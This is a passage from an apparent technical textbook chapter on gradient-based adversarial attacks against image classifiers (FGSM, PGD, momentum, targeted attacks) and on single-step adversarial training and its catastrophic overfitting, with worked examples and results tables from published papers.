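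After the first step, the gradient for the first pixel changes sign, so the attack starts moving that pixel in the opposite direction, which FGSM cannot do. After the third step, the gradient is (−0.5, 5). Following it would lower the first pixel and raise the second, but both are already at their limits, so further steps change nothing.

PGD has raised the loss from 2 to 2.3, three times the increase from FGSM, but it has missed the worst-case perturbation, (0.2, −0.2), which is in the opposite corner and has a loss of 2.4. A run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) reaches it in three steps, which is why attackers often use restarts, fresh runs from other random points.

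### From the basic iterative method to PGD

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, a simple extension of FGSM. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose this number by rule of thumb, to let pixels reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. It leaves little slack, since at ε = 8 a pixel can take one step in the wrong direction and still reach its limit, but with two it gets no further than 6.

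In 2017, Mądry and colleagues kept the signed step and the projection and added the random start. They also let pixels move further in total, relative to the budget, than the basic iterative method does, whose steps add up to 1.25 times the budget at ε = 8 and ε = 16. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 for ε = 8, a total of 1.75 times the budget, and on MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3, a total of about 1.33 times. The attack recomputes the gradient at every new point, although their printed formula leaves the step number off the input inside the gradient, which could suggest that the gradient always comes from the original image. They argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients.

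For a single run, the random start makes little difference on average. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps and found 43.2 per cent accuracy from random starts and 43.27 per cent from the original images. Random starts matter more when the attack is restarted, because without them every run would be identical.

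### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class t. It lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y, so line 3 becomes

δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t)).

The same change turns FGSM into a single-step targeted attack, the form that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives for it.

Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many similar classes, and they considered it uninteresting to make a network confuse two breeds of sled dog. For each image, they targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This attack caused many more errors than the untargeted one, although its goal seems harder. In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the basic iterative method at ε = 16 reduced the accuracy of Inception v3,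 a normally trained ImageNet classifier, to 25.9 per cent. The least-likely-class version reduced it to 0.7 per cent on the same type of network, with the same budget, step size and number of steps. An evaluation with only the untargeted attack would therefore have overstated robust accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

The advantage is sometimes smaller. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, a 40-step targeted attack reduced accuracy to 92.7 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for 40-step PGD. To search thoroughly, an attacker can run a separate attack towards each wrong class, which takes nine times as much computation on a ten-class problem.

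### Why the step uses the sign

Each PGD step solves FGSM's linear problem again, in a small box around the current point. The sign step gives the largest increase in a linear loss for a given ℓ∞ length, so it is the steepest direction under that norm. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives it this way, and *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) interprets the step size as the radius of a trust region, within which the algorithm relies on the linear approximation. The argument still holds with clipping because the allowed region is still a box, as in FGSM.

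A smaller box makes the linear approximation more reliable. The bound on FGSM's shortfall was βε²d, where β measures curvature and d is the number of entries. For one PGD step, the bound on the shortfall from the best point in its small box is βα²d. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, that is 16 times smaller. As the two-pixel run showed, PGD can choose well within each small box and still miss the best point in the whole ball.

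The sign also makes the step size easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues used it. The gradient with respect to the input is often tiny, and Yang and colleagues had to extend their search for a step size past 30,000 when they used the raw gradient.

Some researchers object to using the sign because it discards information about which pixels matter most. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that with two pixels, the sign allows only eight directions of movement. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) replaced the sign with a rescaled gradient and reported an average improvement of 9.5 per cent in untargeted attacks on networks whose weights the attacker does not know. Tao and colleagues scaled each entry using past gradients, and their perturbations also fooled other networks more often.

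Yang and colleagues tested whether taking the sign of the gradient weakens white-box attacks. They compared three updates on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, tuning the step size of each. The first was ordinary PGD, and the second used the raw gradient in place of its sign. The third, which they called raw gradient descent, kept a hidden perturbation that could leave the ε-ball and clipped a copy of it to compute each gradient and to produce the final adversarial example.

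| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw, with hidden perturbation | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The raw gradient was better at first and worse later. Yang and colleagues attribute this to two effects. Signed steps keep moving every pixel, whereas the raw gradient barely moves many of them, and clipping at every step destroys much of the information about gradient size. The first column compares starting points as well as updates, because the signed attack used random starts and the other two started at the original image.

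Across 19 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the hidden-perturbation version beat seven-step signed PGD in 17 and tied in two, with a largest improvement of 1.15 points. The gap shrank with more steps. When Yang and colleagues used their update for the first two steps of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack, measured accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points. Taking the sign therefore weakens a long white-box attack only slightly, though it can have a larger effect on a short attack or one meant for another network.

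Using only the gradient's sign may even help an attack against networks with unstable gradients. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning networks looked much more robust under ℓ2 PGD, which uses the full gradient, but their advantage under signed ℓ∞ PGD never exceeded 4 points. The paper attributes the difference to the sign, which discards the disrupted gradient sizes. But the two attacks also search different balls, so the comparison does not isolate the sign's effect.

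### What PGD approximates

At best, PGD finds a point where no small allowed move raises the loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how close an attack has come to such a point. Their first-order stationarity measure is the largest increase that the linear approximation at the current point predicts for a move to anywhere else in the ball:

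c(δ) = max over ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε of g · (δ′ − δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ.

The term ε‖g‖₁ is the largest value g · δ′ can take, as in the derivation of FGSM, and g · δ is the value that the current perturbation achieves. The measure is therefore never negative, and it is zero when every pixel either has a zero gradient entry or has moved as far as the ball allows in the direction of its gradient.

The closed formula ignores the limits on valid pixel values. Where these limits matter, the first term must use the largest change allowed for each pixel. With that correction, the measure in the two-pixel run falls from 0.65 at the start to 0.125, then 0.05, and finally 0.

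If the loss were concave, meaning it never rose above any of its linear approximations, c(δ) would be an upper limit on how much higher the loss could go, and a value of zero would prove that the attack had found the global maximum. Neural network losses are not concave, so c(δ) can be zero at a point below the global maximum. In the two-pixel example, it is zero both at (−0.2, 0.1), where the loss is 2.3, and at (0.2, −0.2), where the loss is 2.4.

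The measure can be zero at a point that is not a local maximum. Both gradient entries are zero at δ = (2/15, 1/15), where the loss is about 2.13, so the measure is zero as well. But raising one pixel slightly and lowering the other by the same amount increases the loss. The measure is also zero wherever the loss is completely flat, even if the attack has not moved.

A large value is more informative, because it suggests that the attack stopped too early. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results into 20 groups by the measure. Groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher average loss. When they followed 20 individual images, the measure fell towards zero on all of them, but the losses levelled off at widely different values. A value near zero therefore gives little information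 about how harmful a perturbation is. The spread in losses does not show that the low-loss runs missed more harmful perturbations, because some images are easier to attack than others.

PGD may not settle at a stationary point, because a signed step keeps its full length however small the gradient becomes. On the earlier one-pixel loss δ − δ² with a budget of 1, FGSM overshot the peak and gained nothing. PGD with steps of 0.2 from δ = 0 reaches 0.4, steps over the peak at 0.5 to 0.6, and then alternates between the two. Its loss is 0.24 at both points, close to the maximum of 0.25. The version of steepest descent in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) multiplies the sign by ‖g‖₁, which shortens the steps as the gradient shrinks, but PGD omits this factor. Tao and colleagues point out that, as a result, PGD can fail to converge even on convex problems, which have no lower peaks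 where an attack could get stuck.

### Transfer and momentum

An attacker who does not know a network's weights can compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers. Many early iterated attacks transferred less well than FGSM, although they were stronger on the network they attacked directly.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights. At ε = 16, the second copy was also fooled by 56 per cent of the FGSM images that fooled the first, 46 per cent of those made with the basic iterative method and 13 per cent of those made with the iterated attack targeting the least likely class.

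Some of this difference comes from the filtering. FGSM fooled the first copy less often, so the images that passed the filter may have been easier to misclassify in general. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all perturbed images, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method almost disappeared, with error rates on the second copy of 52 and 51 per cent. The targeted attack still did much worse, with an error rate of 32 per cent, only about 10 points above the rate on clean images.

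Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit, exploiting details of one network that others do not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, developed this idea. They argued that repeated small steps lead into poor local maxima specific to one network, and they added momentum, a running total of past gradients, to steady the direction of the search:

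m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α · sign(m).

The decay factor μ controls how much past gradients count. If μ is 0, only the current gradient matters, and if μ is 1, the current and past gradients all count equally. Dividing by ‖g‖₁ stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Momentum needs no extra gradient computations.

Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 for 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1, then tried them on three other networks. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

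| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Iterated, no momentum | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Iterated, with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

They repeated the test with perturbations computed on each of the other three networks. The iterated attack without momentum transferred less well than FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings, and the version with momentum transferred best in all twelve.

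Two further results support the overfitting explanation. Without momentum, the iterated attack transferred less well from Inception v3 as the number of steps grew. But when Dong and colleagues attacked three other networks at once by averaging their logits, the same attack fooled a fourth, Inception v3, on 72.1 per cent of images, compared with 45.7 per cent for FGSM. A perturbation that has to fool several networks can depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

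Dong and colleagues mention another explanation, which their experiment does not rule out. They set α to ε/T, so a pixel reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Steadier directions therefore produce perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm, which may account for some of the improvement.

An attack can transfer better without coming closer to the worst-case perturbation. Both iterated attacks fooled Inception v3 on every image, so the experiment could not show whether momentum brings an attack closer to the maximum loss on the network it targets.

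### The gain over one step, and its cost

The benefit of more steps is easier to see on a network that resists FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, then attacked the network with full access to its weights.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
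| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

At least 10.3 per cent of the test images withstood FGSM but not 20-step PGD, so FGSM missed an adversarial example on at least 18 per cent of the images it failed to break. Seven-step PGD also missed some, since 20 steps lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings gave no significant further decrease, but the remaining accuracy of 45.8 per cent is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

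The computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, FGSM needs 10,000 gradients and 20-step PGD needs 200,000. Restarts multiply the total again, so the 100-step attack with 20 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST needs up to 2,000 gradients per image. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), an accurate estimate of robustness may require a limit of thousands of steps. Its method uses the fixed step size to end many runs early without weakening the attack. For example, it can stop a run that returns exactly to an earlier point, because that run would repeat the same cycle forever.

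The extra computation matters more in training, where the attack has to run again on every batch of images. Seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations to the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation. With FGSM it takes only about twice as much, which is a strong incentive to train against a single-step attack.

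## Networks trained against single-step attacks

A network trained against a cheap single-step attack often resists only that attack, because training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the output of a one-step attack. If δ₁ is the perturbation that the attack computes, the trainer chooses the weights θ to

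minimise over θ the average, over inputs x with true classes y, of L(θ, x + δ₁, y).

The perturbation δ₁ itself depends on θ, because the attack takes its gradient from the network in training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach at least two very different minima. At one of them the network resists every perturbation in the ball:

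L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.

At the other, which they call degenerate, the loss curves so sharply near the data that the linear approximation fails and the step finds a weak perturbation:

L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The left-hand side is close to zero in both cases, so the training loss cannot distinguish a robust network from a degenerate one.

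Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by δ, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is 0.1 − 0.1δ + 0.9δ² + 1.1δ³. The slope at δ = 0 is −0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 0, lower than at the original image. The worst-case perturbation is δ = 1, with a loss of 2. Training on the FGSM example would not change this network, because the loss there is already zero.

### The ImageNet results of 2016

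Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with one-step perturbations aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They perturbed half of the 32 images in each batch. They drew ε at random, up to 16, for each perturbed image because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only at that value. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16.

| Attack | Normal training | Single-step training |
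|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Single-step training more than doubled accuracy against the one-step attack, bringing it within four percentage points of the network's accuracy on clean images. It made almost no difference against the iterated version, and the trained network did slightly worse than the normal one against the untargeted basic iterative method. Even at a small budget of ε = 2, the trained network kept 73.5 per cent accuracy against one step and 29.1 per cent against the iterated attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that getting one might require much larger networks.

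### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, the network correctly classified 76.6 per cent of clean images and between 86.2 and 88.7 per cent of FGSM images, depending on ε. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the norm ball contains the zero perturbation, so the extra ten points or so came from a fault in the test.

This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and the resulting perturbation is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to recognise it. An image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the version perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the version perturbed without it.

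The effect disappeared with the least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label. Accuracy was 72.0 to 73.4 per cent on perturbed images, below the 77.3 per cent on clean images. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the class the network predicts.

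The adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 work showed the same effect, leaking 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody noticed at the time because the perturbations caused many more errors than the leaks prevented.

Label leaking cannot fully explain why single-step training fails. The network whose accuracy fell to 1.5 per cent had been trained on least-likely-class perturbations, which do not leak the label.

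### Measuring how weak the step has become

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in this network. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after one least-likely-class step with the loss after an iterated attack. They write that on a normally trained Inception v3 the step "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", and that the ratio drops to 7% after single-step training.

The figures make sense only as the one-step loss divided by the iterated loss. If "within 19%" literally meant that the step reaches at least 81 per cent of the optimum, a drop to 7 per cent would be an improvement. But the paper treats the drop as evidence that the step has become weaker, and some of its ratios for MNIST networks fall to 0 per cent after single-step training. The iterated attack may also miss the maximum, so the step's share of the true maximum loss could be even lower.

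An attack that reaches only 19 per cent of the maximum loss can still cause an error, because cross-entropy keeps rising after the prediction has changed. One step made the normal network misclassify 69.6 per cent of images.

The directions of the single-step and iterated perturbations also diverged. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface had not simply become flat.

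A network trained against single-step attacks made more errors on perturbations computed from another network's gradient than on those computed from its own. With a budget of 16/256, a step computed on the trained network gave it an error rate of 26.6 per cent, less than five percentage points above its error on clean images. A step computed on a normally trained Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3 per cent. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist within the budget but the gradient at the image no longer leads to them.

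Perturbations made with single-step-trained networks are also weaker against other networks than those made with normally trained ones. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2 per cent of images perturbed with a normal Inception v3, but only 31.1 per cent of those perturbed with the single-step-trained version. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16. A normally trained network kept 16.2 per cent accuracy on one-step images from another normal network and 31.6 per cent on those from a single-step-trained one. If training had only taught the networks to resist one kind of perturbation, that perturbation should have stayed just as harmful to normally trained networks.

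Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurement on MNIST, using the predicted class instead of the true label to avoid label leaking. The step's share of the iterated loss still fell on every architecture, for example from 17 to 0 per cent on one convolutional network and from 49 to 16 per cent on a fully connected one.

The degeneration takes time to appear. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared its losses under FGSM and PGD during training. The losses were close after 4,000 batches and far apart after 60,000. By the end, the loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM step. One of their remedies penalises differences between the network's logits on FGSM examples and on iterated ones.

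### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a random first step of size α, followed by a gradient step that uses the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(n), then x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y)),

where each entry of n comes from a normal distribution. The attack still needs only one gradient. They also made a least-likely-class version and tested it on ImageNet with α = ε/2.

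| Attack | Error, normal Inception v3 | Error, single-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Taking a random step before the gradient step raised the error on the single-step-trained network by 38 percentage points. A random first step also worked better than a gradient first step, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. On a single-step-trained Inception-ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps caused more error (41.6 per cent) than a random step followed by a gradient step (37.5 per cent).

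An MNIST network trained on the randomised attack was more than 90 per cent accurate against that attack but only 18.0 per cent accurate against 20-step PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. Training cannot weaken these perturbations, because it does not change the networks that produce them. This method, ensemble adversarial training, lowered Inception v3's worst error under a set of transferred attacks from 40.8 to 33.4 per cent. It gave no comparable protection against iterated attacks by someone who knew the weights, so it mainly helps against attackers who have to work from another network.

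### Catastrophic overfitting

Three years later, in *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found a form of single-step training that did give substantial robustness to PGD. They drew the starting perturbation uniformly from the whole ball, took one signed step and clipped the result to the ball. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, they did not shorten the gradient step to allow for the random one. They trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

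| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the original image, training stopped early | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an older PGD-trained network, but it falls 4.6 points short of PGD training under the same accelerated schedule.

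The two zeros come from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network gains some robustness early in training and then loses nearly all of it, often within a single pass through the training images (an epoch). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse at around epoch 23 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5 per cent, so FGSM had approximated PGD well until then.

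### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start works by adding variety, since FGSM always places examples at a corner of the box and a network can overfit to the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. Training this way gave an accuracy of 50.64 per cent, compared with 50.48 per cent for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

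They argued that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a uniform start followed by a step of size α, the expected squared ℓ2 length is

d(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

where d is the number of entries. With α = 1.25ε this is about 0.79dε², compared with dε² for FGSM. The linear approximation is more accurate for the shorter perturbation. With α = 2ε the formula gives dε², the same as FGSM, because so long a step carries every pixel to its limit from any starting point. That is the setting in which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed.

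If only the perturbation's length matters, a shorter step without randomness should work as well. At ε = 8/255, FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60 per cent for random starts and 36.35 per cent for full-length FGSM, all with early stopping.

A random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets, but training still fails when the budget increases further. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and random starts extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 the networks trained with random starts had zero accuracy under PGD. With early stopping at 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 22.24 per cent for FGSM training with random starts and 30.65 per cent for ten-step PGD training.

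### Gradient alignment and added noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed to keep the loss nearly linear directly. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point η in the ball:

average of cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y)).

Gradient alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear in the perturbation ball, and it dropped sharply during catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss, which prevented catastrophic overfitting at the larger perturbation budgets tested. Catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network, since a single filter in a one-layer convolutional network can make the loss non-linear enough to defeat FGSM.

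The penalty takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the gradients. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the logits instead, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise, provided they added it to the image itself and did not count it as part of the perturbation. N-FGSM, also from 2022, draws noise from a range wider than ε and does not clip the result back to the ε-ball.

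N-FGSM's perturbations are therefore longer than FGSM's, so shortening the perturbation is probably not the only way random starts help. Noise may also help by changing the point at which the attack computes its gradient, or by making the perturbation harder to predict.

### Newer explanations and remedies

In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the training step. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to lower the loss at the distance where training examples lay, but not between the original input and that distance. They call this epsilon overfitting, and it resembles the problem that led Kurakin and colleagues to vary ε in 2016.

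Their remedy estimates how far the step should go. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step αp. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p · g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, so a falling slope reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − p · g′/‖g‖₁).

For the earlier one-pixel loss δ − δ², a step of 1 changes the slope from 1 to −1, and the formula gives α* = 0.5, where the loss peaks. SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, averages the slope ratio over recent batches and caps the step at 2ε. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel value, between zero and the estimate. Training already computes the quantities needed for the second gradient when it updates the weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

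A drop in the cosine similarity between the same two gradients gives an early warning. In one run of FGSM training, the drop began around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

SORA's advantage was largest on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which several established remedies fail. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA kept 35.54 per cent accuracy, compared with 1.90 for N-FGSM and 1.89 for AAER, which penalises perturbed images whose loss is lower than the original's. The scores were much closer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with SORA at 18.56 per cent, AAER at 17.18 and N-FGSM at 15.52. Teymourian and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for each method throughout. When they searched for better settings for the older methods, they found none that worked on PathMNIST without much worse results elsewhere. A remedy that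 prevents collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other data.

Two other explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. The single-step perturbation would act as the trigger, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. The measurement compares networks only before and after the collapse, so the loss could be a cause or a result of it.

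Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network as its robustness collapsed. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A running average of the weights, which changes more slowly, kept 44 to 46 per cent accuracy under PGD throughout.

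Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent, but the network lost 69 to 77 per cent of its robustness. This fits the two-minima account and also shows that no barrier of high training loss separates the robust weights from the degenerate ones, so training does little to push the weights back once they start to drift.

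The proposed remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined it with a training loss that keeps the logits of clean and perturbed images close. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none of the four runs with resets did. The runs with resets had an average accuracy of 50.45 per cent under AutoAttack.

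The evidence for the resets is weak. Only one of the four runs triggered any, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. Timing is also critical. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the run that needed resets ended at 7.94 per cent accuracy. The method does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

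### The remedies compared

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with about twenty methods under the same conditions. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for some of these methods, along with results for Pan's later method. LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information from the training attack.

| Training method | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
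|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| Pan's resets | 54.6% | 50.5% | 63 |
| PGD, with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |

Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, usually one from before a collapse, so plain FGSM training scores above zero here. Results from single-step methods can still vary widely between runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.3 points for single-step training with random starts, compared with 0.15 for PGD training.

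The best single-step methods come within half a point of PGD training under AutoAttack, with roughly a third to a half of the computation. But the ranking depends on the attack used for evaluation. LIET appears 1.8 points more robust than PGD training under 50-step PGD, but is 0.5 points less robust under AutoAttack. Shorter attacks can be much more misleading. After the collapse that Pan followed, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 per cent on a network that ten-step PGD could almost always fool.

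## Local maxima, starting points and step sizes

An attack that recomputes its gradient at every step can still stop at a perturbation much weaker than the worst case. This can happen even on a linear classifier, if it has three or more classes.

### A trap in a linear classifier

Take an input with two pixels, each of which can change by up to ε = 1, and ignore the limits on valid pixel values. The true class's logit is 2 above the logits of two rival classes, A and B. A perturbation δ closes the gap to A by a · δ and the gap to B by b · δ, where

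a = (2, −1) and b = (−1, 2).

At the clean input, the two rival classes have equal probabilities, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a positive multiple of a + b = (1, 1). FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1), which closes each gap by only 1 and leaves the prediction correct. PGD from the clean input reaches the same corner in smaller steps.

| Perturbation | Gap to A | Gap to B | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
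|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.24 | correct |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | correct |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 5 | 1.32 | A |
| (−1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 1.32 | B |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 0.09 | correct |

The corner (1, −1) closes the gap to A by 3, which changes the prediction, but widens the gap to B to 5. FGSM and PGD push both rivals up at once, and neither ends up high enough to change the prediction.

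The corner (1, 1) is a local maximum. The gradient there is about 0.21 × (1, 1), so the loss would rise only if the pixels went up further, and both are already at their limits. Every small move the ball allows lowers the loss. The stationarity measure c(δ) is zero, as it is at the worst-case corners.

A random start often avoids the trap. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the rivals, the gradient is (2p_A − p_B, 2p_B − p_A). Its entries have opposite signs when one rival is more than twice as probable as the other, which happens when δ₁ and δ₂ differ by more than ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23. PGD with small steps then moves the pixels further apart until it reaches a corner that changes the prediction. If δ₁ and δ₂ differ by less, both pixels rise to (1, 1). The starting points that escape cover (2 − 0.23)²/4, or about 78 per cent, of the square. Two random starts both fail about 5 per cent of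 the time.

Attacking each rival class separately always works here. If the attack maximises only A's logit minus the true class's logit, the gradient equals a at every point, and steps in the direction of its sign reach (1, −1) from anywhere in the ball.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proves that running the attack once per rival class finds the worst case for any linear classifier and any convex set of perturbations, such as a norm ball. Each rival's lead over the true class is a linear function of the perturbation, so a search for its maximum can't get stuck at a lower peak. The worst case is the largest of these maxima.

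They also measured how often ordinary PGD fails on such classifiers by randomly drawing the weights of a one-pixel, three-class classifier a million times. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16 per cent of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39 per cent of the time when just one was. Accurate networks have few reachable wrong classes, so this kind of failure should be more common on them than on inaccurate ones.

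The guarantee also holds for a deep network that is linear throughout the ball, but not for other networks. Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed than separate attacks.

### The claim that PGD is a universal first-order attack

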